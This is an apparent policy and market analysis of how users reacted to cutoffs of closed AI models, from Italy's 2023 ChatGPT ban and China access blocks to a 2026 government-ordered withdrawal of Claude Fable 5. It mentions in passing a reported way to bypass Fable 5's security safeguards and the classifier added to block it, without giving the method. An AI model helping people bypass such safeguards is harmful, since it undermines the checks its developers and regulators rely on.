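Price data can also understate how much a firm depends on a closed model. A firm might move 80% of its requests to an open-weight model as soon as prices rise, because those requests are easy. If only the closed model can do the remaining 20% well enough, a cutoff would still hurt the firm badly.

Most of the tokens that a closed product loses in Lisk's estimates go to other closed products, which would also be unavailable if a government ordered every closed supplier to withdraw. In Lisk's demand model, removing all the closed products would send about 18 of every 100 lost tokens to open-weight models, six times as many as after a small price rise. The other 82 would leave OpenRouter, but this follows from the assumption that half of all demand is already elsewhere. That half includes firms that buy closed models directly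 from their developers, and a complete cutoff would stop them too. The model therefore can't show how many customers would turn to open-weight models if no closed ones were available.

### Large companies and private copies

Large companies mostly buy from suppliers directly, so they barely appear in OpenRouter's data. Some use Vercel's service, and Constellation Research reports that about one in eight of Vercel's enterprise customers ran at least one open-weight model in production in June 2026. Surveys suggest that most of the money still goes to closed suppliers. Menlo Ventures, an investment firm, estimates that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together get 88% of what enterprises spend on models, according to kcalhoon.

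OpenRouter also misses most of the business of the companies that host open-weight models. Fireworks, one of these hosts, says it serves more than 40 trillion tokens a day. At that rate, it serves over twice as many tokens in a week as OpenRouter's ten most used models together processed in October. Neither OpenRouter's total nor its split between open-weight and closed models can represent the whole market.

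Nobody can count the tokens that people process on their own machines, but scientific papers provide indirect evidence because researchers usually name the model they used. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (Dunivin, 2026) searched 21 million articles and found that 44% of the 2026 papers that used a single model family used an open-weight one. The recent growth came from Chinese models such as Qwen and DeepSeek, while use of the Western families Llama and Mistral declined. Researchers at Chinese institutions had 2.23 times the odds of using an open-weight model and account for 44% of the increase since 2023.

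Scientists have a particular reason to prefer open-weight models, because others can repeat their experiments with the same weights, so the figure is weak evidence about businesses. A sanctioned ministry that runs a downloaded model on its own chips doesn't publish papers about it or pay OpenRouter, Vercel or any other company that reports its traffic, so the ministry's use doesn't appear in these data.

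## What users did after national bans and regional blocks

Bans and regional blocks, unlike price rises, cut off even customers who are willing to pay more. Italy banned ChatGPT for four weeks in 2023, and OpenAI and Anthropic refuse to serve China and several other countries. Researchers have measured the effects in Italy and among scientists in the restricted countries, but the evidence on Chinese companies is mostly news reports and anecdotes.

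### Italy's four weeks without ChatGPT

On 31 March 2023 Italy's data protection authority announced a block on ChatGPT, saying OpenAI had no legal basis for the mass collection of personal data to train its models. It lifted the ban on 28 April, after OpenAI responded to its concerns. Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues explain in *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* why economists treat the ban as a natural experiment. The regulator acted over privacy, not ChatGPT's effects on the economy, and it gave no warning, so nobody could prepare. Researchers can therefore estimate the ban's effect by comparing the change in Italy with the change in similar countries.

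Researchers used GitHub to measure how Italy's ChatGPT ban affected developers. GitHub is the largest website for storing and sharing code, and it keeps a public record of what each developer does. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) reported the first results while the ban was still in force, and is the source of the claim that Italian developers' output fell by half. Kreitmeir and Raschky later replaced it with a larger study, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), which did not find that drop. *Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) followed developers through the whole ban.

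| Study | GitHub users | Comparison countries | Part of the ban covered | Change in Italy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) | About 8,200 | Austria, France | First five or so working days | Software releases down about 50% for two days, then normal |
| Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024) | Over 36,000 | Austria, France, Spain | First four working days | No significant change in overall output |
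| Bonabi and colleagues | 88,022 | France, Portugal | All four weeks | Productivity down 6.4% |

The 50% figure refers only to the chance that a developer would publish a release, a finished version of a program that other people can install, on a given day. That chance was about 2.4%, and in Italy it fell by 1.2 percentage points on the first Monday and Tuesday of the ban. The drop appeared only among developers who listed an employer or other organisation on their profile. About 960 of the Italian developers did, so the drop amounts to roughly two dozen fewer releases over the two days. These developers' total activity on GitHub did not change.

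In the 2024 study, Kreitmeir and Raschky measured whether a developer produced anything on a given day. Italian developers were as likely to do so after the ban as before it, but their chance of closing an "issue" (a reported bug or request) fell by about a third. Those with newer accounts were about 10% more likely to produce something in the first two working days of the ban. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT had been giving less experienced developers wrong answers that took time to find and fix, or had been distracting them.

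Bonabi and colleagues found the opposite for beginners, who gained the most productivity from ChatGPT. They argue that four days is too short a window, because programmers design, write, test and revise over weeks. Their study is the better guide to the effect of a lasting cutoff on productivity, though other events in Italy are more likely to influence the result over a longer window. The 6.4% is an average over all developers, including those who had never used ChatGPT. If a third of developers used it, and only they lost output, their productivity fell by about 19%.

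#### Getting round the ban

Kreitmeir and Raschky also looked for signs that Italians were getting around the ban. The easiest method was a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a user appear to be in another country. Italian Google searches about VPNs jumped by 52 points on a 100-point scale on the first working day of the ban, and averaged 21 points above the expected level over the week. Tor, a free network that hides its users' locations, has unlisted entry points called bridges that are harder for firewalls to detect. Italian use of bridges rose by about 9%, while ordinary Tor use hardly changed.

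The timing makes circumvention the obvious explanation for the VPN searches and Tor use, although a search for a VPN doesn't prove that anyone used one to reach ChatGPT, and people use Tor for many other purposes. In their first paper, Kreitmeir and Raschky thought releases fell briefly because developers were spending time finding a way around the block.

Some people evidently didn't get around Italy's ChatGPT ban. Kreitmeir and Raschky point out that many employers forbid VPNs and Tor on their devices. Bonabi and colleagues should also have found little effect over the month if everyone had regained access within a couple of days. They checked whether VPNs or a switch to other AI tools could have distorted their results, and concluded that neither was likely to matter much. So many Italian developers probably went without ChatGPT or used something worse until it came back.

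None of this provides much evidence about open-weight models. GitHub Copilot, a code-completion tool that also runs on OpenAI's technology, kept working in Italy throughout. OpenAI could also end the ban by satisfying the regulator, and a developer who expects a service to return has little reason to spend weeks adapting to another model.

### Scientists in countries that OpenAI doesn't serve

OpenAI has never supported ChatGPT in China, Russia or Iran, where early users needed a foreign internet address and a foreign phone number to open an account. Bao, Sun and Teplitskiy (2024), in *Where there's a will there's a way*, found that scientists in those countries used ChatGPT more than scientists elsewhere despite these obstacles.

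Nobody outside OpenAI has a list of its users, so Bao and colleagues looked for traces of ChatGPT in the abstracts of scientific preprints, which are papers posted online before a journal accepts them. They took abstracts written before ChatGPT's release, 5,000 from biology and medicine and 20,000 from computing, physics and related fields, and had ChatGPT polish each one. They then trained a program to tell the polished versions from the originals by their words. Early versions of ChatGPT, for example, overused "delve" and "intricate" and avoided some common words. The program averages the probabilities from four standard classifiers and labels an abstract as ChatGPT-assisted if the average is above 50%.

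Bao and colleagues tested the program on abstracts it had not seen and on 70 journal papers whose authors had declared that AI helped with the writing. It was more accurate than two commercial detectors. It did not make significantly more mistakes on abstracts from the restricted countries than on others, which matters because AI detectors often misjudge people writing in a second language. It wrongly flagged 2 to 4.5% of abstracts from before ChatGPT's release.

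By August 2023 the program detected ChatGPT in 22.29% of preprints from China and 11.07% of those from countries with legal access. Over the whole period, through March 2024, biology and medicine preprints whose authors all lacked legal access were 7.9 percentage points more likely to show traces of ChatGPT. In the other fields, the difference was 2.2 points. For these figures, Bao and colleagues compared preprints on similar subjects from similar months.

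The first ten weeks are a cleaner test of the restriction because ChatGPT was then the only major chatbot open to the public. Use did not differ significantly between the two groups of countries in that period, so the block had not visibly reduced use even before people had much time to find ways around it.

#### Other explanations

Chinese scientists may have had more to gain from ChatGPT, since many must publish in English, so they might have used it even more without the block. Bao and colleagues also compared only Asian countries where English is not an official language. They again found no significant difference in the first weeks and more use in the restricted countries later. This helps, but it assumes that scientists in Seoul wanted ChatGPT about as much as those in Shanghai. If Chinese demand was much higher, the block could have prevented a good deal of use without pushing it below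 the Korean level.

The method also detects ChatGPT use only when it affects the wording of an abstract. It would miss an American biologist who used ChatGPT to write code but could detect a Chinese biologist who used it to polish an abstract. The prompts that Bao and colleagues chose for the training abstracts may also be closer to what people typed in some countries than in others.

Some of the traces may come from other models. Baidu's chatbot, Ernie Bot, opened to the Chinese public on 31 August 2023, so only the small group with earlier invitation codes could have contributed to the August figures. It could explain part of the gap in later months. Most foreign rivals excluded the same countries as OpenAI.

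More than 80% of the preprints from restricted countries came from China, so this is mainly a study of Chinese scientists, and scientists may be unusually good at finding workarounds. But a market also developed to sell workarounds to anyone who wanted them. Bao and colleagues describe online sales of approved accounts, foreign phone numbers and access through intermediary servers. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) describes commercial resellers that offer closed models at a discount and without regional limits. It examines these resellers' deceptive claims about which model they supply. Some buyers who think they are circumventing a block may therefore be using a substitute without knowing it.

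### OpenAI's block on Chinese API traffic in 2024

Companies had an easier route than scientists did. OpenAI blocked Chinese addresses from the ChatGPT website, but developers in China could often still send requests through the API, sometimes without a VPN, according to Lu's *OpenAI Pulls the Plug on China*. In late June 2024, Chinese developers posted copies of an email in which OpenAI warned that it would block API traffic from unsupported places. Caixin Global's *OpenAI Enforces Harsher API Restrictions on Unsupported Countries* (2024) reported that the block would start on 9 July and also cover Russia, Iran and North Korea. OpenAI did not explain the decision in detail. No government had ordered it, according to GZERO Media's *OpenAI blocks access in China*.

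#### What rivals offered

Chinese AI companies began competing for OpenAI's customers within a day. Zhipu (now Z.ai) offered them 150 million free tokens, and Alibaba offered 22 million. Dong reported in TechNode that Baidu would match the volume customers had been using at OpenAI and move them over for free, but charge for further training and custom work. Dou (2024), in *Alibaba, Baidu, Other Chinese AI Firms Rush to Fill Gap*, counted nearly ten more companies offering discounted migration services, including Moonshot. Shares in iFlytek, one of them, rose 7.8% in a day.

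These offers show how much the companies wanted customers, and the share price reflects investors' expectation that some would come, but neither shows how many did. The offers were for the companies' own hosted services, so a customer who accepted was moving from one supplier that could cut it off to another.

#### What users still had

Many companies could legally keep using OpenAI's models through Microsoft's cloud service, Azure. On the day the emails appeared, Microsoft published a guide in Chinese for moving work from OpenAI to Azure. Customers applied with their company's details or a work email address. According to the news site OODA Loop, a Microsoft spokesperson said in July that nothing had changed for its customers in China, whom it served with models running outside the country.

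Microsoft closed Azure OpenAI Service to individual developers in China on 21 October 2024, citing regulatory requirements, but kept it open to companies (Liu, *Microsoft to Stop Azure OpenAI Service for Individual Developers in China*). Individuals could still use a VPN or a reseller that forwarded their requests from outside China. Developers told Lu that a reseller was generally cheaper than paying for a VPN and their own OpenAI account.

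The closest thing to proof that users switched is a statement from iFlytek. Liu reports that an executive told investors, without giving a figure, that use of the company's API had surged after OpenAI's exit. iFlytek had an interest in claiming growth, and a surge could also have come from the free tokens that Chinese companies were giving away in a price war that had already begun.

Other reports suggest that many developers hesitated to switch to local models. One Chinese technology outlet estimated that these could replace OpenAI's in 80% of common uses, but did not explain how it reached that number. Lu found developers on social media unconvinced, and noted that they had been willing to pay for VPNs and resellers and to accept an unreliable connection even though local models were easy to get. That is fairly good evidence that they thought OpenAI's models were better. Developers interviewed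 for *OpenAI's cut of China's access to its API service* (2024), published by the state-run Global Times, generally expected little effect on Chinese industry.

Lu compares the episode with Google's withdrawal of its search engine from China in 2010. Baidu's share of the search market rose from less than 60% in early 2009 to over 70% in mid-2010. The comparison probably overstates how much OpenAI's rivals stood to gain. Baidu already led the market when Google left, and some of its gain may have come before the withdrawal. In 2024, customers could still get the same OpenAI models from Microsoft.

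### Chinese programmers who kept using Claude

Anthropic's terms also exclude users in China. In September 2025 the company extended the exclusion to firms majority-owned by Chinese entities. This rule can stop a company from signing a contract, but it does much less to stop its employees from paying for personal accounts.

Afra Wang, who writes a newsletter on Chinese technology, met a few dozen AI developers in Shanghai and nearby cities in January 2026 and found none who used Chinese coding tools. They used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, or other foreign products, and mentioned Claude more than any other model. ChinAI's *Claude Code's Future in China?* (2026), by the political scientist Jeff Ding, quotes Wang's account, in which Wang admits that confirmation bias probably played a part. The developers were not a random sample, but if exclusion from Claude had pushed most programmers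 to Chinese models, Wang should have met at least a few who used them.

Ding also translates a popular post on the Chinese question-and-answer site Zhihu by someone who seems to know the industry. According to the post, big technology firms could not buy Claude Code and officially had no connection to it. Their programmers used personal subscriptions and middlemen, or had friends pay, and some firms reimbursed them.

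Users discovered that an April 2026 version of Claude Code contained hidden code for identifying people in China. Anthropic described the code as an experiment to prevent distillation and promised to remove it. Alibaba ordered employees to delete all Claude software from their computers, and on 8 July China's National Vulnerability Database warned that Claude Code had a security backdoor.

The post predicted that every major Chinese technology firm would ban Claude Code by the following Monday, but not all of them did. The official warning let users either uninstall the tool or update to a version without the hidden code, which Ding reads as a sign that officials knew developers might not want to give it up. Still, the episode suggests that Anthropic's attempt to detect users did more to make Chinese firms switch than its rule against serving them. Firms could quietly ignore the rule, but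 secret monitoring of their programmers' computers was a security risk.

The research firm IDC puts Alibaba's coding tool, Qoder, at 47.6% of the Chinese market, but this may overstate how many programmers have switched to it. Ding guesses that IDC surveyed companies. If so, the figure would count a firm that had bought Qoder even if its programmers still used Claude Code. One reader told Ding that Alibaba employees considered Claude better than the model they got in Qoder. This account is second-hand, but a company survey would miss the kind of use it describes.

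### Russia, Iran and other sanctioned countries

Researchers have much less evidence from countries under heavier sanctions. Bao and colleagues separated China from the other countries that OpenAI excludes, such as Russia and Iran. Scientists in those other countries showed more traces of ChatGPT than scientists with legal access, but fewer than scientists in China. So circumvention in 2023 was not limited to China, though the group of other countries is small and they did not publish a separate result for each country in their main comparison.

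Open-weight models have since given people in these countries more to choose from. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 open models and found that total downloads of Chinese models had passed those of American models by August 2025, and that the Chinese lead had grown to more than 400 million downloads by March 2026. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission, counted over 100,000 models built from Alibaba's Qwen. Fortune (2026) reports that Chinese models are popular in many developing countries because they perform well for the price.

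These totals group models by the developer's location and don't show where users are. They also miss much of what would matter in a sanctioned country. A Russian company, for example, could download Qwen once, adapt it, and serve thousands of customers under its own brand. Hugging Face would count one download, and outsiders would learn where the model came from only if the company told them or someone tested it.

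Download counts are even less useful for telling whether a sanctioned ministry uses a model, because the ministry needs only one copy of the weights and can get it from a mirror site or a friendly company.

### Has substitution replaced circumvention?

In 2023, Italian and Chinese users mostly seem to have looked for ways to regain access to ChatGPT. By 2026, Chinese institutions were using Chinese open-weight models on a large scale. Some evidence suggests that excluded users may have stopped trying to get around the blocks once they had a good alternative.

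The strongest evidence comes from Dunivin's count of scientific papers, which separates researchers in China from those elsewhere. Among 2026 papers that relied on a single family of models, Chinese open-weight models appeared in 37.1% of those with a Chinese institution and 9.2% of those with no link to China, after adjusting for field and date. The difference is in the direction one would expect if blocks drive people to substitutes.

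But Chinese researchers might prefer Chinese models even if they could freely use American ones. The models handle Chinese well, local companies host them cheaply, and colleagues already use them. The rest of Dunivin's results point towards this explanation. Open-weight models from other countries, which people in China can also download, appeared in 15.0% of the Chinese papers and 18.5% of the others. If exclusion had simply pushed researchers towards any model that nobody could withdraw, the Chinese papers should have used more of these too. Chinese researchers seem to favour Chinese models in particular, although they may also have judged them the best open-weight ones available.

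Users also moved away from OpenAI in places where it was available. GPT models' share of single-family papers worldwide fell from 80.9% in 2023 to 44.2% in the first half of 2026. A simple before-and-after comparison in China would therefore overstate the effect of the 2024 block, because it would include part of this wider decline.

Dunivin's figures also aren't directly comparable with those of Bao and colleagues. Bao and colleagues detected help with writing, while Dunivin deliberately excluded statements about writing help and counted models that scientists studied or used as research instruments. A Chinese chemist could easily run Qwen on laboratory data and polish the resulting paper with ChatGPT, and would then count as a Qwen user in Dunivin's study and a ChatGPT user in Bao and colleagues' study.

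The same figures show that closed models remain common in Chinese research. Open-weight models, Chinese and foreign together, appear in about 52% of papers with a Chinese institution, which leaves nearly half for closed models. Some of the papers that used closed models had co-authors abroad, some used Microsoft's legal service, and a few used closed Chinese models. The rest, probably a substantial number, got around the restrictions.

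Substitution has grown alongside circumvention, and which one users choose seems to depend on the work. Researchers who need to classify a million documents can use Qwen. The programmers Wang met wanted the strongest coding tool they could find and took some trouble to get Claude. This is what one would expect if users weigh the inconvenience of a VPN against the loss from a weaker model, since in tests open-weight models come close to closed ones on routine work but trail them on long programming jobs.

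The pattern would be easier to confirm with records of which models the same people used before and after a block, but none of these cases has such records. Even developers' locations are hard to determine. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) measures GitHub activity around four changes in American policy and uses the hour of the day to classify it as Chinese or American. Those changes concern chips and export rules, so none of them cut off access to a model. The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 comes closer to a good test, because open-weight models were by then much better than in 2023.

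Exclusion may have affected the companies that make substitutes more than it affected users' month-to-month choices. After ChatGPT appeared, many Chinese laboratories built their first models on Meta's open-weight Llama, according to Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek*, and open-weight models soon became central to Chinese development. When OpenAI cut off its API two years later, these laboratories had products to sell to the customers it turned away. Chinese suppliers similarly gained from the American export rule of 2007, but they had to invent replacements for the restricted goods, while the AI laboratories could download an American model and build on it.

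## The June 2026 withdrawal of Claude Fable 5

For eighteen full days in June 2026, Anthropic's customers could not use Claude Fable 5, the strongest model the company had put on general sale. A government order had cut off users everywhere without warning. These users had much better open-weight models to turn to than Italians had in 2023. But Z.ai released GLM-5.2 four days after the cutoff began, so it is hard to tell how much of users' later behavior was a response to the cutoff and how much to a strong new rival.

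### What happened when

Anthropic offered one model in two versions. Fable 5 had safeguards that blocked many requests about computer security. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 12 June, 5:21 pm Eastern time | Anthropic receives the Commerce Department's letter and disables both models that evening |
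| 16 June | Z.ai offers GLM-5.2 through its API, and publishes the weights a day later |
| 26 June | The department lets listed American organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | The department withdraws the controls on both models |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores Fable 5 on its own services |

Published accounts disagree about the length of the outage. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) counts two weeks, while Vercel called it a three-week suspension. The law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) gives 18 days, which is correct for the controls themselves, based on the first and last dates in Anthropic's notices. Customers who reached Fable 5 through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud may have waited a little longer, because Anthropic promised to restore those routes only "as quickly as possible".

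### The letter and its legal basis

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic to get a licence before sending either model to any country or to any "foreign person" anywhere, according to the text quoted by Bloomberg (2026). That included Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. The letter was an "is informed" notice, which the department uses to tell a company privately that it needs a licence for a particular transaction. The department often sends such letters to stop sales of chips or chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls the breadth of this one unprecedented.

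The order barred only foreigners, but Americans lost access too. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had to disable both models for everyone to be sure of complying. It later said it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. American chip suppliers had also dropped more Chinese customers than the rules required, but they had time to decide, while Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes, according to Spencer Fane.

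Anthropic's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig warned clients that service might break for companies whose software automatically adopts the newest model. It advised those companies to find and reroute every tool that called Fable 5.

Lutnick relied on two legal powers. One lets the department require a licence where goods might reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. The other allows temporary controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds both a poor fit. US rules treat "releasing" controlled technology to a foreigner on American soil as an export to that person's country, but Fable 5 users receive answers and never see the weights.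 The department has said that potential access is not a release, and it treats cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

The department could reply that distillation lets users extract a model's abilities from its answers. But the rules also exclude finished programs from this kind of export, even though a skilled person can sometimes reconstruct a program's source code. The company Legion Legaltech sued over the order on 23 June, a week before the controls ended.

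If a hosted model's answer to a foreigner is not an export, the US government would need some other legal basis to decide who may use the model. Its authority over weights is firmer, because sending someone the weights transfers the technology. However, export rules exempt widely available software, and this exemption would presumably cover weights that anyone can download.

### The terms of the return

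The Commerce Department allowed Mythos 5 to return first. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that Lutnick's letter of 26 June removed the licence requirement for a list of organisations and that he reserved the right to change the list at any time. Four days later, he withdrew the controls on both models.

In return, Anthropic strengthened Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers, blocks more than 99% of attempts to use the bypass that had worried the government. Fable 5 users who trigger it get an answer from Opus 4.8 and a notice saying so. The new safeguards also block harmless coding requests more often than the old ones did.

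Anthropic also promised to give government evaluators early access to models that advance abilities relevant to national security, to tell officials about serious bypasses, and to provide staff and computing power for joint research. It had already worked with the government on testing for nearly two years, but the order evidently got the company to do more.

The order therefore worked as a threat against the supplier. Anthropic could not move its models out of reach of US law, so its outside option was to sell neither of them. Open-weight models made that option worse, because the longer Anthropic's models were offline, the more time its customers had to try a rival.

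Anthropic, not the government, set a further limit for subscribers. They could spend up to half of their weekly allowance on Fable 5 until 7 July, and would then have to pay for it separately. In *Claude make Fable 5 permanent*, Willison (2026) attributes the plan to a shortage of computing power and reports that Anthropic dropped it for its more expensive subscriptions from 20 July.

### Who gained on OpenRouter

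*Quantitative Analysis*, posted online in early July, is the most detailed attempt to find out where Fable 5's users went. It totals the prompt tokens (the text customers send to a model) that each developer's models received on OpenRouter over four weeks in June. It concludes that Anthropic lost share and that GLM "ate" it.

| Developer | 2–8 June | 9–15 June | 16–22 June | 23–29 June | Change from second to fourth week |
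|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai (GLM) | 0% | 0% | 4.7% | 6.7% | up 6.7 points |
| OpenAI | 3.4% | 2.9% | 4.3% | 4.5% | up 1.6 points |
| Xiaomi | 12.3% | 14.3% | 14.3% | 15.1% | up 0.8 points |
| Google | 10.5% | 8.7% | 7.7% | 7.3% | down 1.4 points |
| DeepSeek | 28.9% | 24.5% | 25.3% | 22.1% | down 2.4 points |
| Tencent | 13.6% | 13.2% | 11.3% | 10.6% | down 2.6 points |
| Anthropic | 19.1% | 20.7% | 17.7% | 17.6% | down 3.1 points |
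| MiniMax | 12.0% | 15.6% | 11.6% | 11.3% | down 4.3 points |
| Total prompt tokens | about 24 trillion | 29 trillion | 32 trillion | 32 trillion | up 3 trillion |

The second week includes Fable 5's whole first release, from 9 to 12 June, and the first three days without it. The percentages add up to almost exactly 100 in each of the first two weeks but to 97 and 95 in the last two, so the table omits some developers who appear only later. Those developers are most likely missing from the earlier weeks because the weekly totals leave out less-used models.

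That would also explain why the table wrongly shows GLM at zero. The same analysis puts GLM-5.1, the previous model in the family, at about 63 billion tokens a day in early June, or nearly 2% of the platform's prompt tokens in the first week and a little over 1% in the second. The table's GLM row matches GLM-5.2 alone. With GLM-5.1 included, the family's share rose from just over 1% to about 7%.

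The table cannot be checked directly against OpenRouter's *AI Model Rankings* (2026), which count the models' answers as well as the prompts and leave out requests that customers keep private. Minevich put Anthropic's share of OpenRouter's tokens at about 12% in mid-2026, well below its share in any of the four weeks in the table. The measured share therefore depends heavily on the method, and the direction of change within one method is more reliable than the level.

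### The ban or the launch

Anthropic's share fell by 3.1 points between the second and fourth weeks, but about half of that fall reversed a 1.6-point rise in the second week, when Fable 5 came out. Anthropic's traffic grew by over a fifth between the first and fourth weeks, from about 4.6 trillion to 5.6 trillion prompt tokens, while the whole platform's grew by a third.

Other developers, which the government had not restricted, did as badly as Anthropic. Between the second and fourth weeks, MiniMax lost 4.3 points, more than Anthropic did. As a proportion of their starting share, Tencent lost 20%, Google 16% and Anthropic 15%. A ban on an Anthropic model can't explain why customers left MiniMax and Tencent, but a good, cheap new model from Z.ai can.

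Fable 5 could also have accounted for only part of GLM's growth. If Anthropic had kept its launch-week share, it would have processed about a trillion more tokens in the fourth week than it did. GLM-5.2 processed more than two trillion that week, so even if every missing Anthropic token had gone to GLM-5.2, more than half of its traffic would still have come from elsewhere.

GLM-5.2 was also attractive on its own merits. *Zhipu's GLM-5.2 is the new top open model* reports that it came second to Opus 4.8 on three tests of coding work lasting several hours. It cost about a tenth as much per token as Fable 5, and two popular coding tools, Cline and Kilo Code, added it the day it was released. Open-weight models had also been gaining market share on OpenRouter since March, according to *OSS models decisively overtook Proprietary models in market share*.

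#### The three days between

*Quantitative Analysis* dates GLM-5.2's release to one day after the ban, but the actual gap was four days. For three full days, from 13 to 15 June, Fable 5 was gone and GLM-5.2 was not yet out. If users who lost Fable 5 had turned straight to the GLM family, GLM-5.1's traffic should have risen on those days, but it fell from its usual 63 billion tokens to 42, 36 and 50 billion. Two of the days were a weekend, and GLM-5.1 was much weaker than Fable 5, so most users had better alternatives. Still, the ban by itself produced no visible increase in GLM traffic.

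GLM-5.1's traffic jumped when Z.ai announced GLM-5.2, reaching 231 billion tokens on 16 June and 345 billion on 17 June, then fell as traffic moved to GLM-5.2. The daily figures don't show whether customers tried GLM-5.1 by hand or their software sent requests to it automatically.

#### Launches without a ban

Other open-weight models have grown as quickly without a cutoff to help them. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July, when Fable 5 was back on sale. Vercel reported that K3 ranked eighth by tokens on its service by the end of the month. It also reported that GLM-5.2, which launched during the ban, ranked eleventh in the last week of June, although it reached seventh on single days. Earlier, Chinese models' share of the world market rose from 3% to 13% within two months of DeepSeek R1's release in early 2025, according to an estimate by the research organisation RAND cited in *Quantitative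 Analysis*.

A proper test would need OpenRouter's records of individual accounts. Researchers could compare accounts that used Fable 5 between 9 and 12 June with accounts that used Opus 4.8 but never tried Fable 5. If the ban drove customers to GLM-5.2, a larger share of the Fable 5 users should have moved to it after 16 June. The comparison group would have to be people who usually try new models within days, because anyone who took up Fable 5 that quickly was likely to try GLM-5.2 even without the ban.

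Even this test would miss people who tried GLM-5.2 because of the ban but had never used Fable 5. There may have been some, since the press often covered the model alongside the ban. Comparing GLM-5.2's growth with that of similar models launched in quieter months would capture this effect, and the Kimi K3 comparison suggests that it was not large.

### After the return

Fable 5's daily volume on Vercel's service immediately returned to almost exactly its level before the ban. In July, the model accounted for 13.2% of all spending there, second only to Opus 4.8. Anthropic's share of spending on the service fell from 65% in May to 61% in June and returned to 65% in July.

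Nine in ten teams that used Fable 5 on Vercel's service in July had not used it before. Vercel concludes that the work returned but came from different customers. The high share of new teams may only reflect that the model was on sale for about four days in June, since a full month was bound to bring in many more teams. The figure therefore doesn't necessarily mean that most early users left for good, which would be worrying for Anthropic. It also counts teams rather than tokens, so the returning tenth may have done a large part of the work.

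Payment records support the same conclusion. Ramp, a corporate card company, uses its customers' bills to estimate the share of American businesses that pay each AI supplier. According to Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs*, Anthropic's share rose by 1.4 percentage points to 42.4% in June, the month of the ban, while OpenAI's fell to 39.5%. Anthropic's share reached 43.5% in July and, according to Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2*, 43.8% in August.

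Those figures would not capture a firm that kept paying Anthropic while adding a second supplier. Such a firm might show up in another Ramp measure, the share of AI-buying businesses that pay for platforms offering open-weight models. Fortune (2026) reports that this share rose from 4.5% in January to 6.1% in July, and Ramp's August figure was 6.4%. The share grew by an average of just under 0.3 points a month up to July and by 0.3 in August, so the ban did not start a lasting surge. Ramp adds that these platforms also sell closed models, so the share of firms using open-weight ones is probably lower.

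Fable 5 sold less well to businesses than Ramp's economist had expected, but price may explain this better than mistrust does. In July, Opus 4.8 accounted for 28% of Ramp customers' spending on Anthropic models and Fable 5 for 8%. Willison (2026) takes these figures as support for the view that Fable 5's price had made it less popular.

By September, OpenRouter's ranking had no Claude model in its top ten, while GLM 5.3 Flash was fourth, with 11.4 trillion tokens. Anthropic may still have recovered the share it lost in June, because the ranking lists individual models and Anthropic's customers had spread across several. Cheap models also dominate such rankings, and on Vercel's service in July the average Anthropic token cost 4.4 times as much as the average token from other developers.

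There is little evidence from named firms. The people who switched models in *Quantitative Analysis* are individual developers. One spent a weekend and $20 building two programs with GLM-5.2 and noticed no problems, while others complained that the model went in circles and doubted itself. *Quantitative Analysis* also quotes, from Reuters, the commentator Poe Zhao, who expected "partial routing, not overnight replacement".

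### GPT-5.6 as a milder shock

*Quantitative Analysis* reports that in the same weeks government officials asked OpenAI to restrict the first release of its next model, GPT-5.6, and that the company complied, although its chief executive, Sam Altman, objected to the government "picking winners and losers for access to AI". According to Axios, OpenAI said the government's reviews were not sustainable.

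Customers without early access to GPT-5.6 kept GPT-5.5, so nobody lost a model they were already using and no software stopped working. OpenAI's share of prompt tokens on OpenRouter rose from 2.9% to 4.5% during the second half of June. The delay was short. By mid-July, GPT-5.6 Sol was competing so strongly with Fable 5 that Willison gives it most of the credit for Anthropic's reversal on subscriptions. In mid-September another version, GPT-5.6 Luna, was the most used model on OpenRouter.

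Usage data can't show how many customers would have used GPT-5.6 in June if they could. However, for a few days the newest models of both leading American companies were closed to most of the world. Orders that cover several suppliers at once should push customers towards open-weight models, but in this case customers could still buy the previous generation of closed models, which was good enough for most work.

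The GPT-5.6 episode may matter more as a precedent. An executive order of 2 June had set up a voluntary arrangement in which developers show new models to the government up to 30 days before release. In July Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House committee that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they didn't follow the arrangement (S&P Global, 2026). A full 30-day delay to each closed release would use up about a third of the roughly three-month lead that Raschka measured. Companies could avoid much of that delay by letting officials test a model while company testing was still under way.

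### The security case

Lutnick's stated reason was an unacceptable risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain or use the models, according to Freifeld of Reuters, who saw the letter. The order reportedly came after Amazon told the administration about a way to bypass the safeguards, which raised fears in the White House about Chinese access (RANE (2026)). The administration said that Anthropic had not responded seriously when Amazon raised the problem.

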